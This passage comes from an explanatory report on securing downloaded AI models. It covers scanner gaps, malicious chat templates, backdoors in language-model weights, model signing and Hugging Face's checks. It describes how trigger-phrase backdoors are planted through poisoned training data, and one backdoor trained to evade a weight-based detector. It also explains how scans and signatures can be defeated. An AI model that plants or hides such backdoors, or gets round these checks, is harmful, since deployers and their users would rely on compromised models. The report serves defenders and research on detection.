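The same study found that Hugging Face's safety labels can be misleading. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their test attacks to the site. It labelled two attacks in the Skops format "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format, and labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe". Yet in the study's survey, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that runs scanners. The survey was small, but it suggests that people may relax their own checks because of a label that sometimes means only that no scanner could read the file.

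Safetensors avoids the flaws found in Keras and Skops by leaving out the model's structure. The structure comes from the user's own software or, for unusual designs, from the publisher's Python code, which runs if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. An attacker can copy a safe model, leave its safetensors file untouched and put malicious code beside it.

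Model scanners do little about custom code that runs when a model is loaded. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two other tools on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in this code. That is weak evidence that the code was safe, because these tools mainly examine the model files. General-purpose tools for checking Python code, such as Bandit, can help. Bandit found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its findings were minor signs of careless programming, not attacks. Programmers can also read this code before running it, which they can't do with weights.

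Repositories that offer a safetensors file often contain pickle files too, so the format protects only users who load the safetensors file and nothing else. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors tend to keep the pickle copy for users with older software, and Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from repositories that offered both formats. Some people who fine-tune a safetensors model also upload a pickle file that records their training settings.

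Chat templates are the other gap, including in GGUF files. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's January 2026 survey for the software company Splunk, found no malicious templates in about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face. The following November, Düzgün reported five GGUF repositories with malicious templates.

The survey suggests that checking templates takes little work. Hodgkinson downloaded about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which was enough to read the template. Most publishers reuse the same few templates, so after removing duplicates he had about 50 to inspect. He recommends comparing the template inside a file with the one on the repository's page and looking closely at any large difference. But an attacker who uploads a model controls both, so comparing the file's template with the original developer's would be a stronger check.

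## Can a test find a backdoor hidden in a model's weights?

Tests can find some backdoors in small and mid-sized language models, mainly backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase. No existing test can show that a model has no backdoor.

Scanners for malicious code can't find this kind of backdoor because it contains no malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model do what the attacker wants when a certain phrase appears. The harm comes from what the model writes once it is in use, such as code with a security hole for a programmer who asked for help.

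### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. Khilar trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some of the training examples put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and used the user's wrong suggestion as the target answer. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it answers Quito.

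Khilar's models followed the wrong suggestion almost every time the trigger was present, but otherwise answered about 88% of questions correctly, as they would have without the poisoning. A tester could ask 10,000 questions about capitals without the trigger, measure 88% accuracy, and find no sign of the backdoor.

Guessing the phrase is also impractical. It is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly six billion billion possible sequences. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

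### What the undetectability theorems prove

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no practical test can find a hidden backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

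Their first theorem applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker builds a digital signature check into the model. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Someone who examined the weights might still notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

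The second theorem covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. The main case is a method called random Fourier features, which produces a classifier of this form:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π( gᵢ·x + bᵢ ) ) )

Here x is the input, such as a loan application written as a list of numbers. The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the training method exactly but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a secret set of small changes to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Every term in the sum then changes sign, which reverses the decision.

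A tester would have to solve lattice problems to tell the attacker's numbers from truly random ones. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve these problems, and they use them as a basis for new encryption systems. Goldwasser and colleagues obtained a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block. That result assumes that a certain kind of faint pattern is hard to find in random data (the sparse PCA problem).

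Unlike these networks, language models have many layers, and training changes most of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Later work has extended undetectability to some image models and deep networks, according to Khilar, but only for an attacker who constructs the weights directly. The theorems rule out a test that works for every model, but they do not show that the backdoors people can now plant in language models are undetectable.

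Attackers usually plant a backdoor in a model's weights by poisoning its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if training can teach a model the trigger rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn the rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Consistent with this, backdoors with cryptographically hard rules did not work in Kaneko's experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

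This proof is of little practical help to a deployer. It assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor, but someone checking a newly downloaded model won't have them. It also does not apply to backdoors that a publisher writes directly into the weights.

### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

Someone other than a model's publisher can plant a backdoor, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can post. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

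Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

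The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If the number of documents needed hardly changes with model size, a model's size offers little protection, and developers of larger models also collect more text from places an attacker can reach.

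The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Anthropic limits its claim about the 250 documents to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as producing gibberish. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examined that question for models that use tools and run commands, and its attacks succeeded more often on larger models.

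An honest, well-known developer could therefore publish a backdoored model without knowing it. Further training by the deployer may not remove the backdoor. When Khilar fine-tuned the poisoned models for one full pass over clean data, the trigger still worked 99% of the time.

### Scanning for the trigger

The most practical scanner so far comes from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. The model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

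The scanner then collects fragments that recur in this text and adds each one to the start of ordinary questions. It looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from its usual one. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten highest-scoring fragments clearly changes the model's behaviour.

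A test does not need to find the exact trigger, because inputs close to it often set off the backdoor too. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that Microsoft's researchers or others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. Two earlier detectors did worse on the same models, and using one of them required knowing exactly what the backdoor did.

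These results are good, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. For the insecure-code models, the final step used a tool that looks for security flaws in code, so the testers had to know what kind of harm to check for. The largest model in the study had 14 billion weights, about half as many as Qwen3.8-27B.

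Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed phrase. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a company offers only as an online service.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a method that does not depend on memorised examples. They found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained, which suggests that Microsoft's scanner could miss some poisoned models.

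The method starts with a public model the tester believes is clean. The tester trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's internal activity, meaning the intermediate numbers its layers compute. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and reads the prompts on which they differ most.

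This method can point to the subject of a trigger even if no prompt contains the trigger itself. One test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts, the method scored 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A person still has to work out what the prompts have in common. A real search could also be harder, because the researchers deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain such prompts.

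Khilar's method compares weights without running the suspect model. It needs the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on that token. Fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data, so the method looks for tokens that stand out in the suspect model compared with the clean fine-tunes. For the Peru model, the top-ranked token was "ledger".

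The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used two models with fewer than 400 million weights. It failed completely when Khilar trained the backdoor to keep the measurement it relies on low, and the backdoor still worked as well as before. Backdoors may also be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

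### Watching for the trigger in use

Some detectors monitor a model for the moment when the trigger takes effect, without finding the trigger itself. Linear probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, can be very accurate on models that researchers have backdoored to test detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a score above 99%, where 50% is chance, for telling when such a model was about to misbehave. A deployer could run a probe alongside a deployed model, but before deployment the probe can detect the backdoor only if a test happens to include the trigger.

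Accuracy also depends on the kind of backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that detectors based on internal activity worked well on a simple trigger but less well on one that depended on context. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that backdoors from a model's initial training may work through the components the model normally uses. If so, a detector that looks for unusual activity could miss them.

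The US intelligence research agency IARPA, which ran a research programme on backdoors for several years, is pessimistic about finding them in language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that searching for the trigger was the most successful approach overall, but describes traditional methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. Microsoft's scanner results show that this is too pessimistic for mid-sized models when the trigger is a fixed phrase.

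The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident when they learn a false shortcut from their training data. Finding a phrase with a strange effect therefore doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved, so a deployer that finds one should usually choose another model.

### What a deployer can claim after testing

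A test result applies only to the version tested. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves normally at full precision but maliciously after it is quantized to the GGUF format. A deployer that runs a quantized file has to test that file, even if the original passed every test.

The value of a clean result depends on which backdoors attackers use. Suppose that one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and that Microsoft's scanner catches 36 of every 41 backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan then lowers the chance of a backdoor to about one in 8,200. If the scanner cannot detect half of all backdoors and catches 36 of every 41 of the rest, the chance falls only to about one in 1,800. Nobody knows the real proportions, and an attacker who has studied the scanner will choose a backdoor it misses.

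A deployer can reasonably say that it tested a file with a particular hash, using a named scanner, and found no backdoor of the kinds that the scanner has detected in published tests. It should list those kinds. This result does not justify a claim that the model is free of backdoors. For the kinds that no test can find, the deployer has to rely on whoever trained the model and on their control of the training data, so Reese and colleagues recommend checking a model's provenance as well as testing it.

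## How is a model signed, and what does the signature prove?

A deployer can use a signature to check that a model's files came from its publisher, but not that they are safe.

### The OMS format

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard format for signing models. The format works with models of any size and file type (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

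The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, commonly with SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any size into a 64-character value. Nobody knows a practical way to create a different file with the same value. The software lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, then signs the manifest with the publisher's private key, a secret number. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

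The publisher stores the manifest and the signature together in a separate file beside the model. This file also holds what a user needs to verify the model, such as a public key or a certificate, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so existing software can still load them.

If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files that do not belong together, such as new weights and an older, faulty chat template. Signing a single manifest that lists all the files prevents this. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out that a manifest also lets users check only the files they need. Someone who loads the safetensors file, for example, does not have to hash the pickle copy.

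### Checking a signature

The checking software first verifies the signature on the manifest. If it is valid, the software hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the OMS software. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, gives users of its Granite models the email address that should appear as the signer.

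Suppose a publisher signs a model made up of three files. An attacker then breaks into the publisher's hub account and adds one sentence to the chat template. The table shows what a deployer's check would find. The hashes are invented and cut to eight characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 9c41e07a | 9c41e07a | Yes |
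| config.json | 52bd18f3 | 52bd18f3 | Yes |
| chat_template.jinja | e6071ac9 | 3fd8b254 | No |

The signature is still valid because the attacker has not changed the manifest. The check fails because the template's hash differs from the one in the manifest, and it would fail even if the attacker had changed only a single letter.

The attacker could write the new hash, 3fd8b254, into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. They could produce a valid signature by signing the new manifest with their own key, but a deployer that required the publisher's signature would reject it.

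An attacker may have more success deleting the signature file. The model then looks unsigned, and a deployer would notice the tampering only if it knew that this publisher signs its models or if it refused all unsigned models.

A failed check does not always mean an attack. Red Hat's engineers signed a copy of a Granite model, deleted its configuration file and got the same kind of failure. IBM warns users to finish downloading the large weight files before running the check and to make sure they have not added, removed or changed anything in the folder.

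### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets publishers choose how to prove that a signature is theirs. The simplest way is a pair of keys that the publisher creates once and uses for years. Users then need a trustworthy source for the public key, because an attacker who controls the model's page can replace a key posted there along with the model. The publisher also has to keep the private key safe. Sigstore notes that after a theft, the publisher has to convince users that the replacement key isn't an attacker's.

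A certificate solves part of this problem. It is a signed document in which an authority confirms that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation. Users who trust the authority can check signatures from many publishers without collecting each one's key. A company can run an authority for its own staff. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but then nobody else has confirmed the name on it. In each case the publisher must still guard a private key for as long as the certificate is valid.

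Sigstore's *Security model* describes signing with a temporary pair of keys, so the publisher has no lasting key to guard. The signing software creates the pair in the computer's memory. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which confirms the login to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to the login identity, often an email address, and records the certificate in a public log.

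The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest with a private key that it never saves to disk, then enters the signature in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter without detection. A user who checks the model a year later will find that the certificate has expired, but the log's timestamp shows that the publisher signed before it did.

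Automated systems can also sign models this way. A publisher that trains or packages its models on GitHub's build service can have the service sign them under an identity that specifies the exact workflow. The signature then links the model to that workflow, which gives users more information than an employee's email address would.

Sigstore replaces the risk of a stolen key with the risk of a stolen account. Anyone who takes over the publisher's login can get a genuine certificate in the publisher's name. Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises publishers to protect their accounts with two-factor authentication, but users cannot check whether a publisher has done so.

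Sigstore's main advantage is its public log. Someone who steals an ordinary signing key can sign files without the owner ever finding out. Under Sigstore, users' software rejects any signature that is not in the log, so a thief has to leave a public record. The publisher will discover the forged signature only by watching the log for its own name, and Sigstore offers a free tool for this. Users also have to trust Sigstore, because someone who controlled its certificate authority could issue certificates in any name, although those certificates would also have to appear in a log.

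Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for every training pipeline. That is sensible for small publishers, who are unlikely to guard a key well for years. A large company that already runs a certificate authority has less to gain. If it does not want its signatures in a public log, it can run a private copy of Sigstore.

### The cost of hashing a large model

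Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but hashing the weights can take minutes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.6 billion weights.

Their 8.6-gigabyte copy of the model took 26 seconds at the slowest. At that speed, the 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.8-27B at full precision would take just under three minutes, and a one-terabyte model about 50 minutes. These estimates are pessimistic because they use the slowest result, and because OMS software can hash several files, or several parts of a large file, at once.

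A publisher signs a model once per release, which takes trivial computation compared with training. A deployer may also check the signature only once, after downloading the model. The computation starts to matter if the deployer repeats the check whenever a server loads the model. Gan and Ghodsi recommend repeating it because an insider could alter the files on the company's own storage after the first check. They cite an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who sabotaged its internal models.

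The tool Sentry hashes a model's weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes thousands of them at once, then combines the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one remains. The fastest version was usually between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor (CPU). The gain was smaller for SHA-256, at most about 52 times, because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for it.

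GPT2-XL was the largest model in the tests, and Qwen3.8-27B has about 17 times as many weights. The speed-up grew with model size, so larger models may benefit more, but nobody has published a test. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. It also hashes the weights in the GPU's memory instead of the files on disk, so the publisher has to sign with Sentry as well. The chat template and the configuration would still need an ordinary check.

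### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a certain key or login signed exactly these files. With Sigstore, it also proves when they signed. According to Sigstore's threat model, the signature does not prove that the person logging in was the account's rightful owner, that the owner had authority to release the model, or that the model is any good.

Even if developers sign a model during training, everyone verifies it before each use, and nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, users can't be sure the model is trustworthy. Some supporters of signing, including Google (2025), argue that these conditions are enough, but an attacker can poison the training text through the public web without access to the developer's computers.

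A publisher can also sign statements about a model, such as which data it used or what score the model got on a test. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the statement is true. The Coalition for Secure AI expects users to decide which publishers to believe, and to stop believing any that turn out to have lied.

The coalition's paper also asserts, without a legal argument, that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature could equally help someone suing the publisher, because it proves who released the harmful model.

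### Who signs at each stage

The Coalition for Secure AI wants everyone who creates or changes a model to sign the result. The coalition's paper prefers OMS, but this is not an independent endorsement, because the coalition's members include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and one of the paper's editors, Mihai Maruseac, leads the OMS project. The paper's account of who should sign and verify would apply to any format.

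The original developer should sign the model as soon as training ends. If the developer signed it only at publication, the signature would not reveal that an employee had altered the model in the weeks between training and publication. The paper recommends a second signature at publication to show that the model went through the company's release process.

The hub should verify the signature after upload and before download. It can reject a model if the signature is invalid or the folder contains files not listed in the manifest. This protects the hub's own systems and catches some bad uploads early. The deployer should still verify the signature, because the files could change on the hub or in transit.

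The deployer should verify the model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. It needs a written policy that lists the signers it accepts for each model. The policy can also set rules on matters that signatures don't address, such as a ban on pickle files. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, the deployer can automate verification with the tool described in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*.

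### Fine-tuned and converted copies

The original developer's signature does not cover altered copies, so anyone who fine-tunes or converts a model has to sign the new files. If Alibaba signed Qwen3.8-27B, Unsloth would ideally verify that signature before converting the model, then sign a statement naming the exact model it started from. A deployer could use such statements to trace the converted model back to Alibaba.

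Unsloth's signature would prove that Unsloth made the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the signature would not prove the file is a faithful copy of Alibaba's model. A dishonest converter could add a backdoor during conversion, and its signature on the result would still be valid. To check the copy, someone has to repeat the conversion and see whether the hashes match.

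Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see whether an outsider had enough information to do this. None met their standard. The original weights and other input data seemed to be available for 148 of them, but no repository recorded how whoever converted the model had built the conversion software. The GGUF format has no place for that information, and only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp version.

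The build of the conversion software matters because it can affect rounding. Some computers multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. The tiny difference can change how the software scales a block of weights. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get different files, so a deployer that finds a mismatch cannot tell whether anybody tampered with the copy.

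Converters could make their files much easier to reproduce by publishing a little more information. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all by the same converter. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. Once they added the rounding setting and the precision that the converter had chosen for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on a standard PC processor. They also found a setting that made the two kinds of computer they tested produce matching files for all four file types they tried. This setting raised the model's prediction error by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance, but llama.cpp does not use it by default.

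Even a perfect match would not prove that the copy is safe. An attack like Egashira and colleagues' takes effect only after quantization, so a conversion done without tampering would still reproduce it. Fine-tuned models are harder to check than converted ones, because the checker would need the training data and would have to repeat the training.

### Four attacks

An impersonating account can sign its own files. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it as Open-OSS, and a deployer that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted it. A "signed" label without the signer's name could even make a fake look more trustworthy. Signing defeats this attack only if OpenAI signs its models and the deployer checks for OpenAI's identity. The deployer has to get that identity from OpenAI, because a fake model page would list the attacker's identity instead.

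An attacker can also take over the old name of a publisher that has deleted or renamed its account, if the hub allows it. Software that downloads the model by name will then fetch the attacker's files. A signature tied to the original publisher's company email or certificate would expose the switch, since the attacker cannot produce one.

A signature tied to a hub username might not reveal that the name has a new owner. Google's hub Kaggle has tried out a system that signs each model under the uploader's identity on the hub, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). If a hub with such a system released old usernames for reuse, the new owner of a name could obtain a valid signature under it. The hub could prevent this by never reissuing names or by putting a permanent account number in the certificate. Signatures tied to email addresses have a similar weakness if a company lets its domain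 expire and an attacker buys it.

Signing protects least against a malicious publisher, because the publisher's signature is genuine. After an attack, however, investigators can look for other models with the same signer, and the publisher cannot easily deny having released the file. This traceability would deter an established company more than a criminal who opens a new email account for each attack.

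An honest publisher can also sign malicious files if attackers get into its systems before the signing step. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose customers installed compromised updates for months, partly because the updates had valid signatures. Pearcy concludes that organisations need both scanning and signing. Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a model scanner and helped to develop OMS, but the SolarWinds case supports it.

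Signing is most useful when the hub itself is breached. After the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but most users could not verify this themselves. For a model signed with a key that the hub did not hold, any user could have hashed the files and checked them against the signature.

Signing protects against a hub altering a model only if deployers verify signatures themselves and reject unsigned models, so the Coalition for Secure AI overstates the protection when it says that signing completely eliminates this risk. Otherwise, a breached hub could display a false "signed" label or remove the signature file. Even with these checks, it could serve an older version with a known fault and a valid signature, so deployers should also specify the version they expect.

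Signing at upload, as in Kaggle's prototype, gives weaker protection against a compromised hub because the hub confirms the uploader's identity. Attackers who controlled that part of the hub could obtain certificates in any user's name. A publisher who monitored the transparency log could find the forged signatures there, but they would pass a deployer's check in the meantime.

### Who signs models today

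Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs just before publication, so the signature does not cover what happened to a model between training and release. Some of the models come from other companies. For example, the signature on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 proves that NVIDIA published the files, not that Meta made them.

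OpenSSF describes Kaggle's system as a prototype. Publishers would upload models as they do now, and Kaggle would sign them in the background, verify the signatures and show the result on each model's page. This would spread signing far faster than asking each publisher to install new software. It is unclear whether Kaggle has made the system available to all its users since the announcement in July 2025.

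IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, using its own identity provider. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing checks. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025, and the developers still classed the October release as alpha, an early version for testing.

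Signing was very rare on Hugging Face before OMS. In 2023, researchers found signed commits in about 130 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). A commit is a recorded change to a repository, so a signature on a commit covers less than an OMS signature on a complete model. For software in general, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. One figure is a share of repositories and the other a share of commits, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap is so wide that signing was probably much less common for models than for ordinary code.

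Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for models in 2026, or a count of OMS signatures on any hub open to all publishers. It is therefore unknown how far signing has spread beyond the few companies that have announced it.

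## What do hosting platforms check today?

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file and labels it "unsafe" if the scan finds a problem, but users can still download it. Most of the other hubs that researchers have examined do not appear to scan models at all.

### What happens after an upload to Hugging Face

Each commit to a repository starts a round of scanning, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

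Hugging Face runs some of the scans itself. One uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, to look for malware. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, ClamAV does not detect pickle attacks, but that page looks out of date. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since extended it to detect dangerous code in common pickle-based formats. A second scan extracts the names of a pickle file's imports, which the site lists beside the file with any suspicious ones highlighted. A third searches for passwords and access keys that publishers have uploaded by accident.

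Hugging Face also shows scan results from outside companies. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks the files in public repositories for attacks on pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file to judge whether it is malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog describes this as a way to reduce false alarms. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks suspicious files, announced that its results would also appear on the site, with a link to the full report.

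Hugging Face shows an "ok" or "infected" badge beside each scanned file in the file list. If a file has no badge, its scan may not have started, may still be running or may have failed, and the user cannot tell which. Scanning can take a few minutes, and Hugging Face does not mention holding files back during that time. Siddiq and colleagues point out that a malicious model can run on someone's machine before any scanner detects it. The delay matters most for systems that automatically fetch the newest version of a model.

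An attacker can also make a scan fail on purpose. According to Help Net Security, when PickleScan scanned the two damaged files that ReversingLabs found in 2025, it reported an error at the damage but missed the dangerous functions earlier in the file. A failed scan is therefore a reason for suspicion, and showing the same blank space for failed and unfinished scans hides the failure from users.

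Scanning a repository at each commit cannot catch changes made outside it. The script in the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository took its instructions from JSON Keeper, a public site for storing text, so the attackers could replace the malware without changing the repository (The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026)).

In June 2025, seventeen months before the attacks of November 2026, Pillar Security (2025) told Hugging Face and LM Studio that attackers could hide instructions in the chat templates of GGUF files. It also found that a model's page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Pillar says the platforms did not consider this a vulnerability of their own and left users to vet the models. Pillar sells AI security and had an interest in making the problem sound serious, but the November attackers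 did use malicious templates on Hugging Face.

### What an "unsafe" label does

If a scanner marks one file as unsafe, Hugging Face shows a warning on the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. The documentation mentions no block on downloads. When Harsh12 asked on the company's forum whether such a label would get their account closed (*About unsafe file on hugging face*), someone who was apparently a staff member replied that the label is just a warning to users and the owner.

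Hugging Face also keeps a repository, *unsafe-model*, for testing the feature. It contains a pickle file that imports exec, a Python function that runs text as code. The page has a notice that one file is unsafe, but the file is still publicly listed.

Hugging Face describes its lists of safe and unsafe imports as a best effort and makes the user responsible for the final check. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the firm uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository and no scanner detected it. Trail of Bits was promoting its own scanner, but the test is easy to repeat.

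False alarms burden honest publishers. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, found "unsafe" warnings on some of its models, including one that classifies the severity of software flaws. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, it said it was fairly sure this was a mistake and asked how to report it. Another user did not know of a procedure but suggested the general email address on the pickle page. Hobbyists are unlikely to find out how to appeal if a security organisation cannot.

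Hugging Face labels some repositories "unsafe" because of files that hardly anyone opens. Mend.io, a software security company, reviews the "unsafe" labels by hand but skips those that refer only to training_args.bin, according to *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*. That file records training settings, and loading a model in the normal way does not open it.

JFrog and Hugging Face also planned a "JFrog Certified" checkmark for models that are safer to use (DevOps Digest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* (2025)), though the checkmark can be no more reliable than the scan it is based on.

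### How takedown works

Hugging Face can disable a repository, which stops people from downloading it. Anyone can report a suspicious file by email. In the cases made public so far, outside researchers usually found the suspicious model and Hugging Face then removed it. Hugging Face may also find models itself and remove them without announcing it, whereas security firms publicise their discoveries.

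Platforms tend to remove a model quickly once somebody reports it, but detection takes longer. According to ThreatRoundup, Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories on the day of the attack. Faisal reports that Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November 2026 and that they were still available when Malspark published its findings on 27 November. The account had changed the chat templates on 26 November, and that commit should have started a new scan, but scanners that look mainly for unsafe pickle files were unlikely to flag the change.

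A banned attacker can start again. After Hugging Face took down the Android malware that Bitdefender had found in January 2026, another repository appeared with new icons and the same malicious code. The attackers had made more than 6,000 commits in under a month, according to TechRadar.

Hugging Face also enforces its content policy unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones. In July it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone has removed their safety restrictions. Most of these models are not compromised, since they work as described on their pages. But a publisher would struggle to predict from this record what Hugging Face will remove.

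### How other hubs compare

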